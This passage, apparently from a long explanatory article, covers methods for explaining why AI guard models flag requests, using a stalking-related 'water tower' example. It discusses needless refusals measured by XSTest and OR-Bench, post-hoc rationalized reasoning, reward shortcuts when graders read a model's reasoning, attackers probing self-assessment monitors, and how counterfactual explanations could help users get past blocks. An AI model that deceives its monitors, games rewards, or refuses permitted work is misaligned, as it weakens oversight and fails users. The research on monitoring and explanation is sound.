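Neither method separates all four. Shapley-Taylor gives the water tower request the same scores as a message in which any two parts are enough. Faith-Shap distinguishes those two, but it gives "any two suffice" the same scores as a plain average. It also gives every sentence of the water tower request a negative score, which a moderator could easily take to mean that each sentence makes the request safer. Scoring the triple as well would solve the problem for three parts, but similar confusions can return when a combination has four.

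Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor scores for single parts don't reflect what a part does alongside others. Their example is a task for eleven people that needs at least two of them. Each person adds one unit of value, and each pair loses a fifth of a unit through friction. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, because nobody achieves anything alone and friction cancels the output of the full team. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, which describes the task far better.

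When a method simply tests pairs for an interaction, the result also depends on which other words are present. A and B have an interaction of 1 when C is present, but none when C is missing, because the verdict is then harmless whether or not A and B are there. A pair test that removes everything else from the text would therefore miss this combination. Pair tests also need many more model runs as texts grow. For Archipelago, which You and colleagues include in their comparison, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of parts, and 100 words form 4,950 pairs.

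### Finding the combination in a long text

Searching every group becomes impractical as the groups get larger, since a text of 100 words has more than 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by assuming that only a few groups matter and that these groups are small, usually with no more than about five members.

SPEX first creates many copies of the text with different words masked and runs the model on each. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy transmissions, so that each influential group of words leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. SPEX then decodes these patterns to find the groups and estimate their strength. It repeats this process because each group it identifies makes the others easier to find. The result is a short formula that predicts the model's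 output for any masked copy. Finally, SPEX uses the formula to rank the interactions.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX finds that the two words work as a pair. A more relevant example is a question whose answer depends on three of 128 sentences. SPEX ranked those three, which people had marked as the evidence, as the strongest three-way interaction. A moderator would want the same kind of result if a guard stopped a long conversation because of the ex-wife's wish, the photo and the question.

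SPEX can also expose a model's mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got it wrong 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one. A developer could look for the same fault in a guard that flags harmless requests because they resemble well-known harmful ones.

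The cost is high. For 100 parts and interactions of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this roughly tenfold while keeping the explanations equally accurate. Their method has four steps:

1. Mask random selections of the parts and run the model on each masked copy.
2. Train a cheap stand-in to predict the model's output from the list of parts that remain. The stand-in consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
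3. Calculate the interactions directly from the trees, which requires no further calls to the original model, and keep the strongest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.
4. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate the strengths of these interactions from the original outputs.

The time needed fell about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a larger model that handles images and text, while the number of calls fell by more.

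ProxySPEX also assumes that influential groups usually contain smaller groups that are influential too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, this was true of more than 80 percent of the smaller groups that Butler and colleagues checked. The water tower request meets the assumption perfectly, even though no sentence or pair in it is harmful on its own. This is because ProxySPEX measures a part's influence across copies of the request in which the other parts are randomly kept or removed. Sentence A makes a difference whenever B and C both remain, which is a quarter of the time. By this measure, the single sentences, the pairs and the triple are all equally influential.

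### Why longer combinations are hard to find

The number of needed parts is a bigger obstacle. Random masking keeps each part with a probability of one half, so only one mask in 2ᵏ keeps all k needed parts. With three needed sentences, that is one mask in eight, so about 250 of 2,000 calls return a harmful verdict. With ten needed words, it is one in 1,024, so only about two calls do. A real guard returns a probability rather than 0 or 1, and that probability may rise a little before the combination is complete, which would give the trees more to learn from.

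When harm comes from a combination of words, it therefore makes sense to mask sentences or whole messages instead of single words. The water tower request has 29 words, and its harm may depend on ten of them, but it has only three sentences. Masking larger units gives a coarser explanation, which could point to sentence A but not to "asked our friends not to tell me".

The usual check on these methods can also miss long combinations. Butler et al. and Kang et al. both measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output on randomly masked copies of the text. Very few copies keep all the words of a ten-word combination, so the combination hardly affects this score. An explanation could therefore score very well and still leave out the combination that produced the verdict on the full text.

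Neither paper tests a guard model. Their experiments cover film reviews, reading comprehension and images, and according to both, people find interactions harder to read than separate scores. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, explaining all 10,085 of the monitor's flags with 2,000 calls each would take about 20 million calls, so a service would probably reserve these methods for audits and disputed cases.

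These searches also don't guarantee that they have found the right group. Some researchers instead use verification software to find the smallest set of inputs that provably fixes the verdict, whatever happens to the rest. This is manageable for networks that add up a separate function of each input. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the task becomes as hard as for neural networks in general once the functions can combine inputs, even if each combines no more than some fixed number. In the worst case, the number of verification runs grows exponentially, and even one run can be very slow.

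Refaeli and colleagues also found two ways around this. One works when the interactions fall into small clusters that share no inputs. The other uses a stricter standard of proof, which is easier to check but may lead to a larger set of inputs than necessary. On a dataset of German credit decisions, the method for separate clusters needed 31 percent of the inputs on average to guarantee the verdict, compared with 55 and 66 percent for two simpler methods. The main tests used nine datasets of tables, not texts. A guard based on a language model also doesn't divide into small separate functions, so the result gives no practical way to prove which sentences of a request fixed the guard's verdict.

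### What a group leaves out

Suppose a method finds the group {A, B, C} and gives it a score of 1. The moderator then knows that the verdict needs all three sentences, which is an improvement on three scores of 1/3. But the sentences play different roles, and the group score doesn't show this, because removing any one of them changes the verdict from 1 to 0.

People can mark such relations by hand. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) describes SpanEx, a dataset for which three annotators connected spans in 7,071 pairs of texts and labelled how the spans were related. Each pair consists of a statement and a text that may support or contradict it. Given "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", an annotator connects "two women" with "two men" and labels them as opposites. The other labels are for spans that mean the same thing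 and for spans where one is more general than the other.

When all three annotators connected the same spans, they mostly agreed on the label, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.71 and 0.92. They agreed less on which spans to connect. Among the shortest spans in one half of the dataset, only 831 connections came from all three annotators, while 4,046 came from one. Ray Choudhury and colleagues regard many of these differences as complementary reasons, not mistakes. They also found that six language models relied on the marked connections more than on random ones.

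These labels would not explain the water tower request. Sentences A and C are neither synonyms nor opposites, and neither is a more general version of the other. A useful label would record that A makes answering C dangerous for the person in the photo. B would also need a link because it supplies the clues, and a list of separate pairs would not show that the harm requires all three sentences.

Facts outside the text cause a different problem. Suppose the man sends only B and C, and the service knows from an earlier chat that his former wife is hiding from him. If the guard uses that knowledge, deleting either sentence changes the verdict to harmless, so every method that deletes or masks parts of the message will identify the group {B, C}. That group is correct, but the moderator receives only two sentences about a holiday photo and no reason for the verdict. The service could fix this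 by treating the earlier chat as another part and running the guard without it.

General knowledge is harder to test this way. The verdict also depends on the guard inferring that a woman who asks her friends to keep her address secret doesn't want this man to find her. The knowledge behind that inference comes from the guard's training and not from any sentence in the request, so there is nothing to mask.

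## What does changing one detail reveal about the verdict?

Unlike a score for the whole group {A, B, C}, a counterfactual edit can show what each sentence contributes, because it can replace one detail and leave the rest of the sentence alone. In the water tower request, changing a single word is enough to reverse a correct guard's verdict, and there are at least three ways to do it:

- Delete "not" from A, so that the ex-wife "asked our friends to tell me where". She now wants him to know.
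- Change "she" to "I" in B, so that the man describes "the photo I posted". The clues no longer lead to her.
- Change "towns" to "paintings" in C. The answer no longer gives a place.

Together, the edits isolate her wish, the source of the clues and the kind of help he wants. Deleting whole sentences could not do this, because it would also remove the words around each detail.

A single edit is easy to misread, though. Suppose a faulty guard flags every message that contains "not to tell me". Deleting "not" reverses the verdict of both this guard and a correct one, so the first edit can't distinguish them. The third edit can, because the faulty guard still flags the question about paintings. An edit that reverses the verdict shows that the part it changed was necessary in that message, but not whether any other part was.

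### Listing every change that works

Researchers who use logic to prove how a classifier behaves avoid this problem by listing all the relevant sets of parts. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines two kinds. A sufficient set, or abductive explanation, guarantees the verdict as long as its parts stay the same, whatever happens to the rest. It answers the question "Why?" A reversing set, or contrastive explanation, contains parts that can be altered to change the verdict while everything else stays the same. It answers "Why not?" Both kinds must be minimal, which means a set no longer qualifies if it loses any part.

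Here are both lists for five rules, if the only possible change is to remove a part:

| Rule for a harmful verdict | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal reversing sets |
|---|---|---|
| All three needed | {A, B, C} | {A}, {B}, {C} |
| Any two suffice | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Any one suffices | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A, B, C} |
| Only A matters | {A} | {A} |
| A needed, with B or C | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A}, {B, C} |

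The first three rules have the same Shapley values, but their lists all differ. A single edit separates the rules less well. Changing A reverses the verdict under the first, fourth and fifth rules but not under the other two. Replacing the whole message reverses the verdict under all five, so it can't even distinguish "all three needed" from "any one suffices", although their lists are mirror images.

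Either list is enough to work out the other. Every sufficient set shares a part with every reversing set, because otherwise someone could change the reversing set while keeping the sufficient set fixed, and the verdict would have to both change and stay the same. Conversely, any set that shares a part with every reversing set is sufficient, because keeping it fixed blocks every way of changing the verdict. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that share a part with every reversing set, and the same argument derives the minimal reversing sets from the sufficient ones. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this duality for classifiers.

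In the water tower request, three successful edits establish that {A}, {B} and {C} are reversing sets. The only selection that includes something from each is {A, B, C}, so these three edits are enough to show that all three sentences are needed.

For larger inputs, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) also recommends finding the reversing sets first, which is often faster, and then combining them into the smallest sufficient set. No known method does the second step quickly in every case, but modern solvers can usually do it.

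The lists also show which parts don't matter. If the man adds a sentence about his lunch, it appears in no minimal sufficient set and, because of the duality, in no minimal reversing set. Shapley values, by contrast, can rank an irrelevant part above a relevant one, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved.

A reversing set is a weaker explanation when people can rewrite sentences as well as remove them. {A} is a reversing set because *some* new version of A makes the request harmless, but the version "My ex-wife moved away and blocked my number" does not. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a stronger explanation, which includes the new content and specifies which parts must stay the same to guarantee the new verdict. For the water tower request, it might be that if she had wanted him to know, and he had asked the same question, the request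 would have been harmless whatever the photo showed. The question has to stay the same because asking how to break into her home would be harmful whatever she had told her friends.

Such guarantees are realistic for the systems Ignatiev and colleagues tested, which were neural networks and sets of decision trees with defined input features. No one can list every possible change to free text. For example, a threat that is enough for a harmful verdict is no longer a threat if the writer quotes and condemns it. For a guard model, the lists therefore hold only for a stated range of changes, such as removing sentences.

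### Pairs written by hand

People write many of the edits used to test moderation systems, as they did for the altered memes. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate, then created *HateCheck*, a collection of 3,728 short texts in 29 tests for hate speech. Eleven of the tests contain harmless texts, each a minimal change from a hateful one. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants".

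Google's Perspective flagged 98.6 percent of the texts that openly expressed strong negative emotions, but it allowed only 54 percent of the friendly ones. It was right on 3.8 percent of negated hate, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die. SiftNinja, another commercial service, allowed every friendly text, but it also allowed 92 percent of the hostile ones. A test with only hostile texts or only friendly ones would have made one of these services look almost perfect.

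Those scores are out of date, but researchers still use the design. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, commercial services still failed one of HateCheck's contrasts, replies that argue against hate, although at least two of the five services ran models from 2023.

XSTest applies the same principle to chatbot requests. Its privacy questions come closest to the water tower case, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on whom it concerns. Llama 2 refused to say where the British prime minister's office was, though the address is public. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to too much emphasis on what a question asks for and too little on whom it is about. The 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 52 percent of questions about fictional characters' private details.

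*aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, still includes both the safe and unsafe halves of XSTest. Newer guards such as Arbiter raise few false alarms on the safe half, but scoring the halves separately can hide how rarely a guard judges both questions in a pair correctly. A guard that is right on 60 percent of the safe questions and 60 percent of the unsafe ones might be right on both in as few as 20 percent of pairs.

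OR-Bench focuses on wrongly refused requests. Its hard subset, OR-Bench-hard, contains no harmful requests, so a model that answers everything gets full marks. Refusal rates can also mislead in a less obvious way. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) used 100 prompts from XSTest and 100 from OR-Bench to check whether a new kind of safety training caused needless refusals. A rival method scored better, and the paper suggests this was partly because it suppressed some of the content instead of openly refusing.

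None of these collections fully tests what makes the water tower request difficult. Each XSTest prompt is one sentence, and HateCheck by design excludes cases that need social or conversational context.

### Edits found by search

Nobody can write a matched pair for every flagged request, so a service would need to produce edits automatically. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, do this by masking parts of a prompt with underscores. They look for the parts responsible for a feature of the model's output, such as toxicity, but the same search would work on a guard's verdict:

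1. Mask each part separately and run the system again.
2. Record every part whose removal brings the score below a chosen threshold.
3. Combine the remaining parts into pairs, then larger groups, and test those, skipping any group that contains an explanation already found.
4. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

With sentences as the parts and a correct guard, the search would find every minimal reversing set. In the water tower request, these are {A}, {B} and {C}. In a message with three separate threats, the only such set contains all three, so the search would find nothing until it masked them together.

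Masking words gives messier results. One 17-word prompt, about a news site's article on the Confederate flag, led Llama 3.1 to produce toxic text in 9 of 100 runs. Masking any one of five words, including "Under" and "high", reduced this to 2 or fewer. The results for those two words may be correct, but they wouldn't help a moderator. For Llama, the search found an average of 5.00 explanations per toxicity prompt, which is the limit, so it probably stopped before finding them all.

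Random variation adds to the problem. A second model produced toxic text for the same prompt in 6 of 100 runs, and a word counts as an explanation if masking it brings that number below 5. A word with no influence would pass this test by chance about 28 percent of the time, although the five words reported for this prompt passed by a wider margin, with 0 or 1 toxic outputs. A guard that always gives the same verdict on the same text would avoid this problem.

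### Edits written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent replacement instead of leaving blanks. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), one model edits the text and the classifier under study judges the result. If the verdict stays the same, the first model gets feedback and tries again. The process stops as soon as an edit changes the verdict.

When Llama 3.3 edited news articles to change the topic a classifier assigned to them, a method that makes one attempt succeeded 42 percent of the time, while iFlip, which makes repeated attempts, succeeded 90 percent. The gain was smaller, from 40 to 57 percent, when the model edited texts that may support or contradict a paired statement. iFlip's successful news edits were also less similar to the original articles, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.71 for the one-attempt method, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

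If the model that gave the verdict also writes the edit, the edit still needs checking. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such edits reverse the model's own answer and whether they are as small as possible. They used predictions about income, house prices and heart disease based on only two to four facts, so they could run a model on every possible combination and find the smallest change that reversed its answer.

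When free to make any change, OpenAI's o3 always reversed its answer, but it overshot the smallest change that would have done so by 16, 42 and 50 percent of the possible range in the three tasks. To make a house expensive, it often chose the largest size and the most rooms available. When the instructions asked for the smallest change, o3 hardly overshot, but only about 40 percent of its edits reversed the answer. The other six models had the same trade-off, and none found the exact smallest change more than 32 percent of the time. Telling one model to predict its own answers first barely helped.

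Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, studied ordinary text and ten open models. The table gives the share of edits that reversed the model's own answer for the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Model | Film reviews | Whether one statement follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 22% |
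| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models did clearly better, while Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with general ability. The results may not conflict, because Mayne and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 27 billion parameters. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close an edit stayed to the original, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

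In another condition, the researchers had the model name the important words before editing them. This made its explanations more plausible, because the edits better matched human judgements of the relevant evidence, but less faithful, with the largest Qwen model's success on film reviews falling from 94 to 83 percent.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, show that the check can go wrong if the original answer and the instruction to edit stay in the conversation, because they influence the second answer. A fair test therefore has to present the edited version in a new conversation. On income predictions, one Mistral model's edits worked 53 percent of the time in a new conversation and 99 percent with the earlier messages still present.

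All three studies used models that are now old, and none covered verdicts about harm. Reversing a verdict is less informative when the verdict is about harm, because almost any unrelated question is harmless. A guard that replaced the water tower request with a question about bread would score perfectly on reversal without explaining why the original request was harmful.

A service can remove most of the unnecessary changes from a proposed edit with little compute. It can run the guard on the edit in a fresh conversation, then undo the changes one at a time. If the verdict stays harmless after a change is undone, that change was unnecessary. A smaller edit may still exist elsewhere in the text.

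### Choosing among edits

The three one-word edits to the water tower request are equally small, so we can't choose between them by size. A moderator who sees only the change to "paintings" might think the guard objects to any question about towns. Showing all three edits prevents this misunderstanding here, but a long message might have dozens of such edits.

The smallest edits also produce strange requests. If the ex-wife had asked her friends to tell him, he would hardly need the photo, and few people ask which paintings contain a water tower and a ferry. A guard's verdict may change just because the text is odd. The riddle version reads more naturally but changes more words, so it is harder to tell which change reversed the verdict.

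Changing only one detail is harder in a conversation because the assistant's replies depend on what the user has said. If the man's first message had said that his ex-wife wanted him to know where she lived, the assistant would not have answered with sympathy. Keeping that reply makes the edited conversation incoherent, but if a new one is generated, the reply may have changed the verdict instead of the edited detail.

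Some relevant facts may not be in the messages, as when the ex-wife was mentioned only in an earlier chat. The search for edits has to cover that chat too, and any description of the user that the guard received.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to explain when such a description would change its refusals. One description said the user was a certified sex education teacher, and another said the user worked for a children's homework programme. But the model's refusals were so stable that the descriptions almost never turned an answer into a refusal, and the trained model never learned to predict that outcome. Researchers studying the influence of context need cases where it changes the verdict, such as the water tower pair.

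### Showing the edit to the user

Counterfactual edits are attractive for blocked users because they suggest what to do next. Goethals and colleagues cite the example of a loan applicant who learns that a smaller loan would have been approved. The applicant can act on this only by asking for less money, but the man in the water tower request could act on the edit to A by typing a different sentence, without any change in what his ex-wife wants.

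Knowing which details change a verdict can help both honest and dishonest users. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses attributions to find the words behind needless refusals, with up to 82 percent accuracy on one model, so that a service can reduce those refusals without retraining. Goethals and colleagues suggest that explanations could help testers find prompts that lead to toxic output. In their experiment, 3.0 percent of outputs were toxic when prompts were based on explanations, and 2.3 percent when they were based on the original wording. With only 100 prompts in each group, that difference could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that explanations help either testers or people seeking toxic output.

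The danger also depends on the kind of edit. The edits to B and C change what the assistant would help with, so a man who followed them would no longer get help finding her. The edit to A changes only a claim that the service can't check. A sensible policy would show users the edits that change the task, and show edits to unverifiable claims only to moderators and developers. Honest users would sometimes lose out, because a man whose ex-wife really had set him a riddle might never learn which missing detail caused the refusal.

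## Can a written reason state the combination, and is it the real reason?

The three one-word edits to the water tower request leave a moderator to work out how the ex-wife's wish, the photo and the question fit together. A written reason can state the connection directly:

> "He wants to use his ex-wife's photo to work out where she lives, although she has asked their friends not to tell him. Nothing suggests that she has changed her mind. He may only be curious, but an answer could put her in danger."

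Highlighted words could not express most of this. "Although" links sentence A to the other two. "Nothing suggests" marks a missing fact, and the message has no words to highlight for it. The man never states his purpose, so "he wants to work out" is an inference from all three sentences, and "he may only be curious" shows that the inference is uncertain. A written reason can also include facts from outside the message. If he had mentioned her wish in an earlier chat, the reason could start with "On Monday he said".

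But a faulty guard that flags every message containing "ex-wife" could produce the same three sentences.

### Statements of what a post implies

Much of the early work on written reasons dealt with hate speech. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues asked two annotators to write separately what each implicitly hateful post implied. The statements start with a target group, followed by "do", "are" or "commit", and then what the post attributes to the group. For the post "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white", the implied statement might be "non-white people are bad neighbours".

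The pattern suits stereotypes, which are claims about groups, but not the water tower request, where the harm lies in what one man wants to find out about one woman. The annotators also wrote these statements without reference to any system's decision, so the statements explain posts rather than verdicts. Models trained on them were not effective at spelling out the implied message.

One proposed remedy was to supply the missing background from a knowledge graph, a large collection of linked facts. *Tox-BART* (Yadav, Masud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the choice of facts mattered. Adding relevant facts to a language model called BART raised its score on *Latent Hatred* from 38.4 to 47.2 on one common measure, but lowered its score on another collection, SBIC, from 72.2 to 68.4. Replacing the most relevant facts with the least relevant or random ones did not necessarily lower the scores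 of the generated explanations. If random facts work about as well as relevant ones, the improvement on *Latent Hatred* probably didn't come from what the facts said.

Yadav and colleagues then gave BART short labels instead of facts. In one version, a classifier supplied labels such as "threat" or "insult". In another, the labels came from the dataset's human annotations, such as the type of implicit hate. The second version scored 47.7 on *Latent Hatred*, about the same as with the graph facts, but a moderation system would not have a human annotation for a new post.

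### What similarity scores measure

All these scores compare a generated explanation with one that a person wrote. BLEU, the measure just quoted, counts the short runs of words they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the balanced version of the score is

2L / (m + n)

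Suppose a person explains the water tower verdict in 17 words: "The man wants to find his ex-wife, who does not want him to know where she lives." Two generated reasons would score as follows.

| Generated reason | Longest shared sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The man wants to find his ex-wife, who does want him to know where she lives." | 16 words | 32/33 = 0.97 |
| "She is hiding from him, and the answer would reveal her town." | 1 word | 2/29 = 0.07 |

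The first reason scores almost perfectly even though it misstates the one fact that makes the request harmful, while the second is correct but scores close to zero.

A third measure, BERTScore, matches words by similarity of meaning, so it handles different wording better, but it can also give vague explanations high scores. On SBIC, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a BERTScore of 90.1, while the version of Tox-BART with classifier labels had 64.5. Twenty people then rated both systems' explanations of 17 posts. They found Tox-BART's more specific (3.67 against 3.27 out of 5) and better at identifying the target group (0.78 against 0.49). GPT-3.5 tended to use phrases like "racist stereotype", which are close in meaning to the human explanation but too vague for a moderator to know what the stereotype is. Seventeen posts is a small sample, but the human raters ranked the two systems in the opposite order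 from BERTScore.

None of these measures can detect an unfaithful reason. The person who writes the reference explanation has read the request but doesn't know how the guard works. A guard that reacts only to the word "ex-wife" would still get a perfect score if it wrote the same explanation.

### Reasons written before the verdict

A language model produces each word on the basis of the words before it, so a reason that comes before the verdict can at least influence it. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, trained two small open models to explain a post first and then label it. The training works roughly like this:

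1. Take a small number of labelled posts, at most 256 for each label.
2. For each post, have the model write one explanation for the correct label and one for each incorrect label.
3. Train the model to prefer the explanation and label that are correct over those that are not.

The second step relies on the models' tendency to agree with whatever they are told. A persuasive explanation therefore proves little, because the same model can write one for every possible label for the same post.

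Nghiem and colleagues evaluated the results in three ways, including accuracy, which was good for so little data. The larger model, a version of Meta's Llama, reached an average F1 of 0.64 on HateXplain and 0.69 on *Latent Hatred*. The same model trained on all the data without explanations scored 0.72 and 0.62. The amount of data and the training method both differ, so the comparison can't show whether writing a reason improves the verdict.

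Crowd workers also chose between the two models' explanations for 342 posts from HateXplain. They preferred Llama's for 73 of the 98 normal posts and were fairly evenly split on offensive and hateful ones. But the researchers had told both models the correct label, so the workers were not judging explanations of the models' own verdicts. Preferring one explanation also doesn't show that either was good.

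Finally, GPT-4o-mini checked whether each explanation supported the label that followed it, and at least 96 percent did. But with F1 scores between about 0.6 and 0.7, many of the labels must have been wrong, and nearly all of the wrong ones must have come with an explanation that supported them.

The paper's example shows how easy consistency can be. Llama's explanation begins with the claim that the post uses "coded or indirect language to disparage a person or group". This is nearly the definition of implicit hate given in the model's instructions, so the same sentence could precede almost any verdict of implicit hate.

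Guard models for chatbots also now write their reasoning before their verdict. To train GuardReasoner (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write about 460,000 reasoning steps for 127,000 examples whose correct labels it could see. GuardReasoner learned to write such steps before its verdict. It then trained further on examples it got right only some of the time, learning to prefer the correct outputs. Its main results are F1 scores on 13 benchmarks, which measure how well the verdicts match the correct labels but don't test whether the written steps led to those verdicts.

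OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, reads a policy along with the text and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, so a service can change its rules without training a new guard. Having a written policy also makes reasons easier to check. If the policy forbids helping people locate someone who is avoiding them, a good reason can cite both that rule and sentence A. But OpenAI, too, mainly tested whether the verdicts matched the correct labels under each policy.

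### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic now has Claude write reasons about its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how this works. After each reply, the service adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Claude's answer covers:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
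- the kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation of what led to the assessment.

The user never sees this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation. Those details come from a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's post, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). According to the summary, self-assessment adds less than 2 percent to the computing needed to run the model, whereas some separate safety classifiers use nearly a quarter as much computing as the system itself. Self-assessment needs little extra computing because the service still has Claude's processed version of the conversation in memory, so no second model has to reread everything.

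In the three-message version of the water tower request, Claude would assess the conversation after A, after B and after C. It should find nothing harmful after A. After C, it might report a privacy harm, assign a priority, and explain that the man is trying to locate a former wife who doesn't want him to know where she is. A moderator could compare the three assessments to see when Claude's judgement changed. Recording the refusal separately is also useful because the moderator can then see whether the assistant went along with the request, which the scores from Pramod and colleagues' monitors did not show.

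On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they wouldn't count any combined harm that both systems missed.

The low false-positive rate greatly helps moderators. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, a system with this rate that caught 78 percent of the harmful ones would raise 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. About 7 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with less than 1 percent for the monitor in that example.

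#### How Claude learned to do this

Claude learned self-assessment in two stages, according to 凤凰网. First it imitated assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. Then it received rewards in simulated conversations for using a valid format, correctly flagging violations, choosing the right category and subcategory, correctly recording refusals, and assigning a priority close to the stronger model's.

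None of the six rewards depends on the explanation, so Claude would lose no reward if it flagged the water tower request correctly but blamed the ferry. The 78 and 94 percent figures don't measure the explanations either. Claude may well write good ones, since it had good examples to imitate, but these results are evidence only about its flags and priorities.

Other results do suggest that the flags depend on more than familiar words. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the omitted type hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80 percent. Larger models also detected more violations. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16 percent and the largest caught 96 percent. These figures presumably come from a different set of conversations than the 78 percent figure.

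#### Harm that emerges

Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as a way to identify "emergent harms", and since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. "Emergent" could mean harm that builds up over a conversation, or new types of misuse. Several of the reported discoveries fit the second meaning better, such as attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train other models, and agents that exceeded their authority. Another reported discovery was a group that used Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams. Each coding task in that case may have looked ordinary, which would make it a case of combined harm, but the summary doesn't include enough detail to tell.

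Claude judges the whole conversation after every reply, so it has the information it needs to recognise harm that builds up over the conversation. The overall figures can't show how often it succeeds, because they combine these conversations with ones that contain a single openly harmful request.

Each night, the system also groups its flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to a safety team. This could expose a harmful project spread over many conversations, if some of them look suspicious on their own. It would not help if the man wrote A on Monday and asked a plain question about ferry towns on Thursday, because neither chat would produce a flag to group.

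#### Can the model judge its own reply?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model that answered a request also judges whether the request was harmful. A separate guard may understand less, but it has not already been influenced by whatever led the first model to cooperate. O'Shei expects services to keep both self-assessment and separate guards.

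If the man in the water tower request falsely claims that his ex-wife sent the photo as a riddle, and Claude believes him and helps, Claude will probably also judge the conversation harmless, and its explanation would repeat his story. Mascellino's account of the bulk-email operation describes a similar case in which a model's written reasoning supported a purpose that the user's own files contradicted. A separate guard could believe the riddle story too, so using one helps mainly when the first model has accepted something that a fresh reader would doubt.

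Anthropic's tests are another reason to keep other safeguards. When self-assessment blocked replies immediately instead of working in the background, attackers still succeeded 54 percent of the time, down from 79 percent. Immediate blocking lets attackers see which attempts failed. According to the news summary, Claude also inherits the stronger model's blind spots, and a model that had learned to deceive people in its replies could also lie in its assessments.

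### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model doesn't have to be deceptive to give an unfaithful reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looks for reasons that a model makes up to fit an answer it already favours. One way to find them is to ask a comparison in both directions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether it is shorter. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't have reached both answers by sound reasoning. (LEG's researchers used opposed questions for a similar reason, to remove labels that depended on how they had asked.)

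The rates of such after-the-fact reasoning varied widely:

| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

These models are old, and the lower rates are encouraging. But the test detects only contradictions, so a guard that flags every request containing "ex-wife" and always gives stalking as the reason would pass.

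In another kind of test, researchers add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the written reason mentions it. For a guard, the cue might be a word that it associates with threats. Models that reason at length before answering have mentioned such cues much more often than older models, but the rate depends heavily on the type of cue.

#### When training discourages the true reason

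Training can also make reasons less faithful. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model could earn rewards through shortcuts, which are solutions that score well without doing the task properly. The grading system also had access to the model's written reasoning, so what the model wrote there could raise or lower its reward.

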